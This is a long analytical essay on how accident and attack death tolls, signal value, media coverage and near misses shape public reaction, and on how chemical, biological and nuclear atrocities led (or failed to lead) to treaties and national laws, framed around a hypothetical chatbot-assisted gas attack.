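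Many analysts assumed that the exponent was above 1. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones. Some European regulators still use charts to limit how often accidents of each size may happen. If the limit falls steeply enough as deaths rise, an accident ten times as deadly has to be more than ten times as rare.

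### What an accident reveals

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) drew on several empirical studies to argue that no formula based solely on the number of deaths (*N*) was well enough justified as a measure of an accident's impact on society. One reason was that people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. An event's signal value is what people think it reveals about future danger, as distinct from the harm it did.

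Some invented numbers show how an event's death toll can differ from the change in how many deaths people expect in future. Suppose people had expected an attack like the one on the station once every fifty years, with sixty deaths each time, or 12 deaths a decade on average. If the attack convinces them that one will happen every five years, they now expect 120 deaths a decade. That increase of 108 exceeds the sixty who died. If the gas had leaked in the attackers' van and killed only three people, the public might still have concluded that untrained people could now make such a weapon, and the increase might have been almost as large. A coach crash that killed sixty people would not change most people's expectations.

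Signal value helps explain why Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time, did so much damage to nuclear power, and why the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, drew such a large response. But it is hard to use for prediction because it depends on what people believed beforehand, which researchers have seldom measured. Anyone can also explain a large reaction afterwards by saying the signal must have been large.

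In a 1987 article on risk perception, Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated many hazards on a series of scales. Their ratings varied mostly along two dimensions: dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and capable of killing many people at once, and unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that seem new, invisible or poorly understood. Slovic argued that an accident's signal value, meaning how strongly people take it as a warning of further harm, depends on where the hazard lies on these dimensions. On this view, a small accident at a reactor can alarm people more than a train wreck that kills many.

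*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of research on how people judge disasters, describes two surveys that fit this idea. Both asked people to choose between safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died. In the nuclear power survey, people focused on the possible number of deaths and paid little attention to the probability. In the road accident survey, they cared more about how often accidents happened. Their answers implied an exponent of about 0.84 on the number of deaths, so a crash killing 100 people would count like about 48 single deaths. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the nuclear survey dealt with thousands of deaths and the road survey with a handful a year.

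Terrorism seems to resemble nuclear power in how strongly people react to it. *Event-Driven Changes in Homeland Security Risk Perception* (Lundberg, 2026) used online surveys from 2016 about ten hazards and found that attacks such as the Orlando nightclub shooting raised concern significantly, while natural hazards had less effect.

Poison gas would presumably score high on dread however often terrorists used it, but unfamiliarity is more likely to fade. Most people already know what a chatbot is, so the unfamiliar part of the station attack would be that one had helped three amateurs make a weapon, and that would be new only for the first few attacks.

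### From an event to an institution

Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried in 1988 to explain how a small event can have large consequences, and a large one small consequences. They called their account the social amplification of risk. Applied to the station attack, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The attack happens, and the police, hospitals and witnesses produce the first descriptions of it.
2. Journalists, experts, officials and campaigners select parts of the story and repeat them. They may emphasise the gas, the attackers' politics or the laptop.
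3. The public interprets these accounts using what it already fears and whom it already trusts.
4. People change their behaviour. They avoid stations, cancel subscriptions or write to their representatives.
5. Regulators, courts, insurers and companies respond, and their responses become news, which can carry the effect to firms and cities that had nothing to do with the attack.

The reaction can grow or shrink at any of these stages. If the police released the laptop's contents a month after the funerals, the story might already be about chemicals. The framework's weakness is that it can fit every outcome, so an investigator can use it to decide where to look but not to predict how strong the reaction will be.

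### Trains, islands and numbness

Research suggests that each additional death affects people less as the toll rises. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that when many lives were at risk, people were largely insensitive to how many a programme would save. They called this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way a candle transforms a dark room but makes no visible difference to a bright one. Numbing corresponds to an exponent below 1. With the exponent from the road survey, an accident that killed 1,000 people would seem about seven times as bad as one that killed 100.

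Catastrophe aversion is the opposite preference, for spreading a given expected number of deaths over many small accidents instead of risking them all in one. Officials have often assumed that the public has this preference, but Rheinberger and Treich classify only three of the 19 survey results in their table as catastrophe averse. They classify thirteen as leaning toward the opposite preference and three as mixed.

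In one of these surveys, researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. When the researchers asked how to spend a safety budget, 23 per cent chose preventing large accidents. Slovic and colleagues found a similar result in 1984, when more than 70 per cent of several hundred students preferred reducing accidents that killed one person to reducing accidents that killed 300.

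Not all thirteen results are evidence of indifference to catastrophe. In one experiment, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10 per cent chance of dying, or give it all to the northerners, leaving them with a 5 per cent chance and the southerners with 15. Both plans lead to ten expected deaths. All but one participant chose equal doses, which technically counts as accepting a greater risk of catastrophe. But the standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small to notice, so the participants were surely choosing fairness.

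Wording also affects how people respond to the same number of deaths. In a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, Tversky and Kahneman offered a choice between a certain result and a gamble with the same average number of deaths. 78 per cent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but 72 per cent chose the certain result when they were described by how many would be saved.

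Even so, the London answers suggest that one huge accident does not horrify people more than many small ones, which is hard to reconcile with the public's reaction to September 11. One possible explanation is that the researchers told people how many would die and often how likely each accident was, so an accident could not teach them anything about the future. After a real attack, people are trying to work out what to expect next. If so, concentrating deaths in one event adds little horror in itself, and a large event provokes a disproportionate reaction mainly when it changes what people expect.

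Officials may not share the public's preferences. Twenty-two senior French administrators gave strongly catastrophe-averse answers, though they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their jobs. In Sweden, members of the public preferred preventing frequent single deaths on the roads, while about 40 per cent of public administrators took each side and the rest were indifferent. If this pattern is general, a large death toll might influence officials more than it influences voters.

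Governments may also be blamed more for a series of small attacks than for a single large one. Participants in the road study said that the authorities should answer for repeated small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. Similarly, a minister could plausibly call the station attack unforeseeable, but would find it harder to say that about the thirtieth stabbing planned with a chatbot.

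### Volcanoes, famines and the Olympics

Most people learn of a disaster from the news, and the death toll alone does not decide what editors cover. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examined 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002, about one in ten of which American network television covered. They then calculated how many deaths each kind of disaster needed to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, controlling for the country, the date and the number of people affected.

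| Disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by about ten percentage points, but being a volcano rather than a food shortage raised it by 64 points, and it takes an enormous number of deaths to make up that difference. The last figure in the table is very rough because the sample contained only 38 food shortages, and changing the estimate for them by one standard error would multiply or divide the ratio by about five. The order of the list, with sudden, visible disasters at the top, is more reliable than the numbers. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal*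 (2017) points out the unfortunate result that slow disasters leave more time for prevention but attract less of the attention that might prompt it.

An engineered disease would at first be among the disasters on this list that draw the weakest reactions, at least while it was confined to a foreign country. People would react to a gas attack in a station more as they do to a fire or an earthquake.

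The reaction also depended on what else was in the news. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the day a student wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the attack but not the storm, and the United States sent no relief. A similar storm had struck India a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks reported it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

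Two storms could be a coincidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether disasters got less help when unrelated events filled the news. A disaster during the Olympic Games needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American relief. A disaster when competition for airtime was at its highest needed about six times as many deaths as one when it was at its lowest. The Olympics don't affect how severe a disaster is, so coverage itself probably influenced officials. For disasters on the borderline of being newsworthy, they estimate that a story raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The average effect over all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, since some would receive relief without coverage and others wouldn't receive it even with coverage.

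Declaring a foreign disaster was a small decision that, at the time, let an ambassador spend up to $25,000. Passing a law that a large industry opposes is harder, and one evening's news coverage would presumably influence that decision much less.

The death toll matters somewhat more in newer data. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, analysed 135 million articles from 123 countries published since 2016. Foreign coverage of a country rose by 7.4 per cent after an earthquake and 2.9 per cent after a technological accident such as a transport crash, but showed no consistent rise after floods or droughts. Deaths were among the best predictors of coverage, which increased markedly once a disaster had killed more than 20 people, as the station attack would. Yet the type of disaster, its duration and the number of deaths together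 explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in coverage. Adding measures of the ties between countries raised this to 19 per cent. In their model, a storm that kills 43 people in Italy gets as much attention in the German press as one that kills 100 in Bangladesh.

### When chance prevents the deaths

Experiments suggest that an attack that fails by luck often reassures people, even though its signal value is almost as high as that of a successful attack. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which only luck had prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's. In further experiments, people told about near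 misses chose riskier options than people who were not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

How people react to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Dillon-Merrill, in *The Perception of Terrorist Events to Improve Risk Communication*, found that people relaxed when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, because the system seemed resilient. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened made the system seem vulnerable and counteracted the false reassurance. Officials have some influence over how people see a near miss. A study of problems during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, reported in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that the agency recognised near misses more often when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the work.

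Failed terrorist attacks frighten people at first. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) reports a field study and two laboratory experiments in which concern about similar attacks declined over time. People's sense of how close the attack had come to succeeding also declined, so a legislator who wanted to use a failed attack to pass a law would need to act soon after it.

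Reassurance is sometimes justified. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, use "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance. If an AI company spots a plot and the police arrest the plotters, the public learns that a safeguard works. If the plotters' gas fails because they bought the wrong container, the public learns only that the plotters were unlucky, though news reports might call both events foiled attacks.

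### A first attack and a tenth

If the first chemical attack widely attributed to AI killed three people, the toll would be far below the threshold of fifty and lower than in many road accidents. The work on signals and dread still predicts a strong reaction, because the public would have learned that amateurs with a chatbot could make a weapon it had thought beyond them. The reaction would be much weaker if the attackers had used knives, or if the news broke during a war or an election. If nobody died, many people might even be perversely reassured, because officials could truthfully say that the weapon had not worked.

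A tenth attack that killed 150 people would lead the news, but its effect on opinion about AI would depend on the previous nine. If those had killed similar numbers, people would have come to expect such attacks and would learn little from another. They would direct their grief and anger at the attackers, and perhaps at a government that had failed to stop the series. If the previous nine had killed two or three people each, the toll would surprise people and matter a great deal, mainly because it would suggest that AI-assisted attackers had become far more competent.

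The spacing of the attacks could also matter. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were about 7 per cent more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, the opposite of the "disaster fatigue" they were looking for. Ten attacks in a month might therefore reinforce one another more than ten spread over ten years, which would give people time to get used to them.

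Nobody has tested these predictions on AI, and the studies behind them measured ratings, airtime and small amounts of aid, not laws. Still, the predictions suggest that a fifty-death threshold could be a poor guide to political reactions. It would exclude the first attack, when the public might be most willing to accept new rules for AI, and include the tenth, when much of the debate might be about policing.

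## Whether mass-casualty attacks produced international weapons agreements

Some of the worst attacks of the past century led to treaties, but an attack's death toll predicts treaties as poorly as it predicts news coverage. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima led first to a plan that failed. After a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury killed one person, governments tightened a global treaty in under two years.

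Weapons are a closer parallel to AI misuse than reactors or banks are, because someone intends the harm and governments can try to ban the tools used to cause it.

### Gas was illegal before anyone used it on a large scale

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, most of the governments present promised not to use projectiles that spread poisonous gas, but two refused to sign. The chemical weapons specialist Jean Pascal Zanders writes in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (The Trench, 2025) that some delegates doubted whether gas would be less humane than other ways of killing, since nobody had tried it. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, and both sides were soon using gas. Gas killed about 90,000 men in the First World War, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank.

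A reference article from EBSCO describes how exaggerated casualty figures, war poems and photographs of blinded soldiers then turned the public against gas. Even so, a general ban came only almost seven years after the end of the war. The victors forbade Germany to have chemical weapons but kept their own. In Washington in 1922, a committee of experts concluded that nobody could control the production of poisonous chemicals, because most of them had ordinary industrial uses. It proposed legalising the use of gas against armies and fleets and protecting only cities. The United States blocked this, and five naval powers agreed on a full ban in a treaty that also restricted submarines. France disliked the submarine clauses and never ratified the treaty, so its ban on gas never took effect.

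The ban that did take effect came out of a conference on the arms trade that opened in Geneva in May 1925. The United States proposed including chemical weapons. Small countries with no chemical industry saw that trade limits would leave them unable to retaliate, while industrial powers could still make their own gas. The delegates also found, as the experts in Washington had, that weapons and industry used the same chemicals. They gave up on restricting trade in chemical weapons, adapted the Washington wording and signed a one-page protocol on 17 June. Poland, which feared Russia and had lost hundreds of thousands of people to epidemics, had asked them to add germ warfare, and nobody objected.

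The Geneva Protocol bans only the use of chemical and biological weapons, so governments could go on making and storing them. It came ten years after the gas attack at Ypres and somewhat broadened the promise governments had made in 1899. The war made the agreement possible, but it also depended on a conference called for another purpose and wording taken from a failed treaty. Anyone drafting an AI treaty after an attack would face the same problem that the chemists could not solve, because a model that explains chemistry to students can also explain it to attackers.

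### Iraq's gas and a perfume bottle

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran for much of the 1980s. The CIA later estimated that they caused more than 50,000 Iranian casualties, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. In early 1984, UN investigators found that Iraq had broken the Geneva Protocol and had bought some of the materials for its weapons through legitimate trade.

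Several governments responded by restricting chemical exports, "to meet the political requirement for a response", according to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*. The phrase suggests they felt they had to be seen to act. The controls differed between countries and buyers tried to get around them, so Australia proposed a meeting to align the controls. Fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985. The Australia Group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union, but it remains an informal arrangement among suppliers. The suppliers could set it up quickly because they did not need the consent of Iraq or any other country that wanted the weapons.

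In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of people. Five years later governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, owning and using chemical weapons. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In a guest post for the blog The Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Richard Price (2013) presents the convention as the world's response to Iraq's attacks. He also notes that governments largely ignored those attacks at the time, much as they had quietly tolerated earlier uses of gas outside the industrialised world.

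The attacks only partly explain the chemical weapons treaty. Diplomats were negotiating it well before Halabja, and the end of the Cold War removed a large obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union, which held most of the world's chemical weapons, agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stockpiles. If the Cold War had continued, Halabja might have led only to tighter export controls. No new treaty followed Egypt's gas attacks in Yemen in the 1960s, although *Not Crossing a Red Line* (Mauroni, 2015) estimates that they caused perhaps 3,000 casualties.

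Once the convention existed, a much smaller attack led its members to change it. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were found seriously ill in Salisbury. Britain accused Russia of poisoning them with a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors can check. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules, the first time they had expanded them. Russia, which denied responsibility, accepted the decision after the others agreed to additions it had proposed.

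### The bomb, a fishing boat and Cuba

The atomic bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, by the usual estimates. The event and its cause were obvious to everyone. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to control atomic energy. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first and would not surrender its veto. By the end of 1946 the plan had effectively failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

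Everyone involved agreed that the world had changed, but the change gave each side a reason to want the atomic bomb. Americans also did not regard the atomic bombing of Japan as a catastrophe. In August 1945, 85 per cent approved of it, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), though by 2015 only 46 per cent thought it had been right. The United States was the only country with a bomb to give up, and its public had the most reason to be glad of it. Governments did not agree on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968.

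A nuclear test caused more pressure for rules on nuclear weapons than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test codenamed Castle Bravo. The explosion was far more powerful than the bomb's designers expected, and fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The nuclear powers began negotiating a test ban in 1958 but could not agree on inspections to detect secret underground tests.

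The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Near misses often reassure people, but this one seems to have persuaded the two leaders that avoiding war had depended too much on luck. They avoided the problem of inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Most of the nuclear tests in history took place after it was signed, the great majority of them underground. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that later treaties nonetheless built on these modest measures.

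### Bans with no massacre behind them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, including their production. No recent attack prompted it. Britain had proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately, because talks covering both chemical and biological weapons were making little progress. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced the American biological weapons programme. American officials doubted that such weapons were of much use to a country with nuclear weapons, and a ban might discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons. The lack of inspections made the treaty easier to sign but also easier to break, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining.

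There had been earlier incidents. In 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah near an army site that had been testing nerve agent, which turned many Americans against chemical and biological weapons. Before 1945, Japan had killed large numbers of Chinese people in germ attacks and experiments. The United States gave the scientists responsible immunity in return for their data, and the subject received little attention in the West for decades. The killings therefore could not serve as a focusing event for people who had not heard of them.

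In October 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. From 1989, the Red Cross had brought doctors, lawyers and soldiers together to discuss the danger, and Human Rights Watch had publicised the weapons programmes. The United States dropped its opposition shortly before the agreement. Negotiators could also attach the ban to an existing convention as a protocol. The protocol is narrow and still lets armies use lasers to aim weapons and measure distances, which matters far more to them than blinding people.

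The following table puts these cases beside the Syrian ones.

| Event | Toll | What governments agreed | Lag | What else helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in the First World War, 1915–18 | About 90,000 killed | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 10 years from Ypres | Wording from a failed treaty; a conference on the arms trade |
| Egyptian gas attacks in Yemen, 1960s | Perhaps 3,000 casualties | No new treaty | None | Little outside pressure |
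| Iraqi gas attacks on Iran; UN finding in 1984 | More than 50,000 casualties over the war | Australia Group, 1985 | About 1 year | Only suppliers had to agree |
| Halabja, 1988 | Thousands killed | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 5 years | Talks already under way; end of the Cold War |
| Ghouta, 2013 | 1,144 to 1,466 killed | Syria joined the convention | 24 days | Threat of air strikes; Russian pressure; existing treaty |
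| Chlorine attacks in Syria from 2014 | 188 counted deaths by early 2019 | UN investigations; OPCW power to name attackers, 2018 | 4 years | Russian vetoes |
| Salisbury, 2018 | 1 killed | Enlarged schedules, 2019 | 1.7 years | Existing treaty; Russian consent |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 killed | Baruch Plan failed; treaty against nuclear spread, 1968 | 23 years | Rivalry over who would disarm first |
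| Castle Bravo test, 1954 | 1 early death, many people irradiated | Partial test ban, 1963 | 9 years | Cuban crisis; no limit on underground tests |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Near miss | Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | Under 1 year | Five years of earlier talks |
| No mass-casualty attack | None | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Doubts about military value; no inspections |
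| No mass-casualty attack | None | Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | None | Red Cross campaign; existing convention |

The lag between an attack and an agreement depends on which event one counts from. The Chemical Weapons Convention came five years after Halabja but nine after the UN finding on Iraq. If gaps this long are allowed, almost any treaty follows an atrocity, so the order of events alone does not show that the atrocity caused the treaty.

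The quick results are more convincing, and in each case governments built on an existing treaty or on negotiations already under way. Syria joined the existing Chemical Weapons Convention, and after the Salisbury poisoning its members expanded its list of controlled chemicals. Negotiators had already worked on the test ban for five years. Governments did not write a new binding weapons treaty from scratch within two years of an attack in any of these cases, which makes the conventions signed five months after Chernobyl look exceptional.

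The Chemical Weapons Convention would apply to the station attack. It covers almost every country and requires its members to outlaw chemical weapons within their borders. Governments could respond to the sixty deaths by enforcing it better, without negotiating about AI. A new AI treaty would probably take years, if the history of treaties on gas weapons is any guide, and might start by banning certain uses of AI without restricting the models themselves.

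### One large sarin attack and hundreds of small chlorine attacks

Syria is the closest real case for studying whether people see an attack as a decisive event or as part of a gradual change. Its government used chemical weapons for years in the same war, usually in small attacks and occasionally in large ones, so researchers can compare the reactions.

President Obama drew his "red line" in August 2012, when he said that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would change his calculations about military action. Reports of small attacks began that December. By June 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Syrian Chemical Weapons Activity, 2012-2022*, American intelligence had high confidence that Bashar al-Assad's government had used chemical weapons several times, but the United States did not strike.

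On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports a 2026 tally of at least 1,144 dead and other research that puts the toll at up to 1,466. Obama threatened air strikes but had little support. The British parliament voted against taking part. A Reuters poll published three days after the attack found that 60 per cent of Americans opposed a strike and 9 per cent favoured one. Obama asked Congress for approval and seemed likely to lose the vote in the House of Representatives.

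Then a reporter in London asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to prevent an American strike. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Within about 90 minutes, Russia's foreign minister called to suggest working on that idea, which the two governments had already discussed privately. On 14 September, 24 days after the chemical attack, Syria submitted the papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy, and the UN Security Council promised to impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again.

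Governments clearly treated the Ghouta attack as a turning point. But public anger is a poor explanation for the agreement, because most Americans did not want the threatened military response. That threat made the deal possible. Russia's influence over Assad also mattered, as did the availability of inspectors who could start work within weeks.

Reports of chlorine attacks began in April 2014, before the last declared weapons had left Syria. Syria had not declared chlorine, which has many civilian uses, as part of its arsenal, but using it to harm people breaks the convention. Schneider and Lütkefend (2019), in *Nowhere to Hide*, confirmed 336 chemical attacks between 2012 and 2018. About 90 per cent came after Ghouta, and at least 89 per cent involved chlorine. Medical workers and rescuers counted 188 deaths from chlorine, fewer than one per attack, but treated more than 5,000 injured people.

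The response to chlorine attacks was much weaker. The Security Council condemned the use of chlorine in March 2015 and that August created a team to identify the attackers. When the team blamed Assad's forces, Russia questioned the team's competence and, in November 2017, vetoed an extension of its mandate. Obama said in 2015 that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, though EA WorldView quotes him as adding that its use in bombs could still be prohibited. The German research institute SWP concluded in *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* that chlorine had "blurred the red lines".

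Al Mauroni, who directed a US Air Force centre that studied unconventional weapons, defended the weaker response, arguing that chlorine was a minor hazard compared with nerve agents, that chemical weapons had caused perhaps one per cent of the war's more than 200,000 deaths, and that Assad's conventional attacks were the real crime. By February 2018 some observers feared that chlorine attacks had become normal. The legal commentary site Verdict (2018) noted that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, acknowledged the repeated use of chlorine but was more concerned about sarin.

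The size of a chemical attack seems to have affected how governments responded at least as much as whether the weapon was sarin or chlorine. Small sarin attacks in spring 2013 led to little more than calls for an investigation. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired missiles at an air base two days later. A year after that, chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. Schneider and Lütkefend count Douma as the 324th chemical attack by Assad's forces, yet the United States, Britain and France bombed three chemical weapons sites within a week.

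Hundreds of small attacks had therefore not made governments indifferent to a large one. This counts against the sceptics' view that people used to AI-assisted crimes would react little to sixty deaths in a station. The comparison is imperfect because Donald Trump ordered both rounds of strikes, and Obama might have reacted differently. The sceptics are right about the small attacks, which governments tolerated for years although they killed more people in total than the Douma attack.

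Even that tolerance may not have come from getting used to the attacks. Russia was protecting an ally, and from 2014 the United States was more worried about the Islamic State group, which had seized large parts of Syria and Iraq. Each attack also needed its own investigation in a war zone. An outside observer would struggle to tell a government that no longer cared from one that could not get a resolution past a veto.

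People still argue about Obama's decision not to enforce his red line. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, thought that Obama had damaged American credibility by not striking. Obama's defenders reply that air strikes would have destroyed at most 25 to 30 per cent of the arsenal, whereas the deal removed far more. Both sides now have to account for what Assad kept. Syria's new government, which replaced him after he fell in December 2024, told the OPCW in June 2026 that he had hidden a production facility, two storage sites and munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

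The small attacks did eventually change the rules, but only years after the first chlorine attack. The first change gained enough support only after a large attack in Douma and a poisoning in Salisbury, England. In June 2018, the convention's members gave the OPCW the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria, which bypassed the Russian veto. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026.

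### Taboo or usefulness

Scholars disagree about why governments usually avoid using these weapons. Price argues that the weapons are taboo, as does Nina Tannenwald in her work on nuclear weapons. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* explains that a taboo is stronger than an ordinary rule because people find breaking it so abhorrent that they do not even consider it. Other scholars argue that the weapons are seldom worth using, or that an enemy would retaliate in kind.

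If taboos restrain governments, a strong response to the first AI-enabled attack could establish one. But if governments give up only the weapons they can do without, an attack is less likely to lead to an agreement, because AI is much harder to do without than biological weapons or blinding lasers.

Price sees the reaction to Ghouta as evidence of a taboo against chemical weapons. Both sides denied using gas, which would have been unnecessary if they had thought it acceptable. About 100,000 people had already died in the war without any country seriously considering intervention, but one chemical attack nearly led the United States to intervene. In his view, a rule can survive being broken if other countries treat the act as a violation. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) still maintained that the later attacks had not eroded the taboo overall.

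The chemical weapons expert Richard Guthrie, quoted by The Century Foundation, instead described a 2016 attack in Syria as part of a "slow and steady diminishing of the taboo". The book *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that applying the taboo to Syria made the crisis worse. Schneider and Lütkefend also found that gas helped Assad terrorise people in rebel areas until they fled or surrendered. This may explain why his forces kept using gas, while fear of the reaction may explain why they mostly used a less deadly kind and always denied it.

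Survey experiments test public opinion more clearly, though not what governments do. In July 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that began when Iran attacked an American warship. The United States could invade, losing an estimated 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians in the hope of ending the war. According to their summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When another group read about a conventional air attack that would kill the same number, 67 per cent preferred the attack.

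The difference of 11 percentage points roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" put people off. This shows some aversion, but far too little for a taboo. The number of victims affected approval even less. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that about 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 civilians or two million. However, the share who preferred the strike fell below half when the toll was two million.

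Asking people about an imaginary war may exaggerate their willingness to kill. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question with variations, found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. The type of weapon also matters more in some studies than in Sagan and Valentino's. In *Too Brutal for War*, Americans favoured cyberattacks most, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often supported a strike with a more acceptable weapon even when another would have been more effective or killed fewer people. If people judge attacks on themselves in the same way, an AI-enabled cyberattack would provoke less horror than a gas attack that did similar harm.

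Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, suggests that the non-use of nuclear weapons may depend on the restraint of elites, since public support for using them is high and easily changed. But public attitudes can also influence elites. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment in which British parliamentarians and British and American government employees became more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike when they read that the public supported it.

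In 2025 Sagan and Valentino tested which arguments could reduce public support for a nuclear strike when people also heard the opposing case. Moral and legal arguments had little effect. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, the most effective argument was that an American strike would set a precedent and encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Campaigners who wanted an AI treaty after the station attack might therefore have persuaded more people by warning of further attacks than by condemning that one as immoral.

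## Whether attacks and near misses changed national laws on dangerous materials

National legislatures can respond to an attack faster than treaty negotiators because they don't need a rival power's consent. Japan outlawed sarin about a month after a cult released it in the Tokyo subway. But the number of people harmed predicts national laws no better than it predicts treaties. The United States did not restrict the supply of dangerous germs after a cult infected 751 people, but did so after a man ordered some by post and harmed nobody. Three decades after a fertiliser bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, the country had still not finished its rule on selling that type of fertiliser.

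### A salad bar and a parcel

In September and October 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella to keep other residents from voting in a county election. Nobody died, and state health officials at first suspected careless food handlers. The attack was exposed a year later, after Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. Two of the deputies went to prison, but Congress did not tighten controls on the supply of bacteria. The federal scientists who had investigated the outbreak waited until 1997 to publish a full account, partly because they feared imitators.

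The attack never caused a moment of shared alarm among the public and officials. At first they thought it was food poisoning, and by the time they learned it was deliberate, it was one of many crimes known to have been committed by the group.

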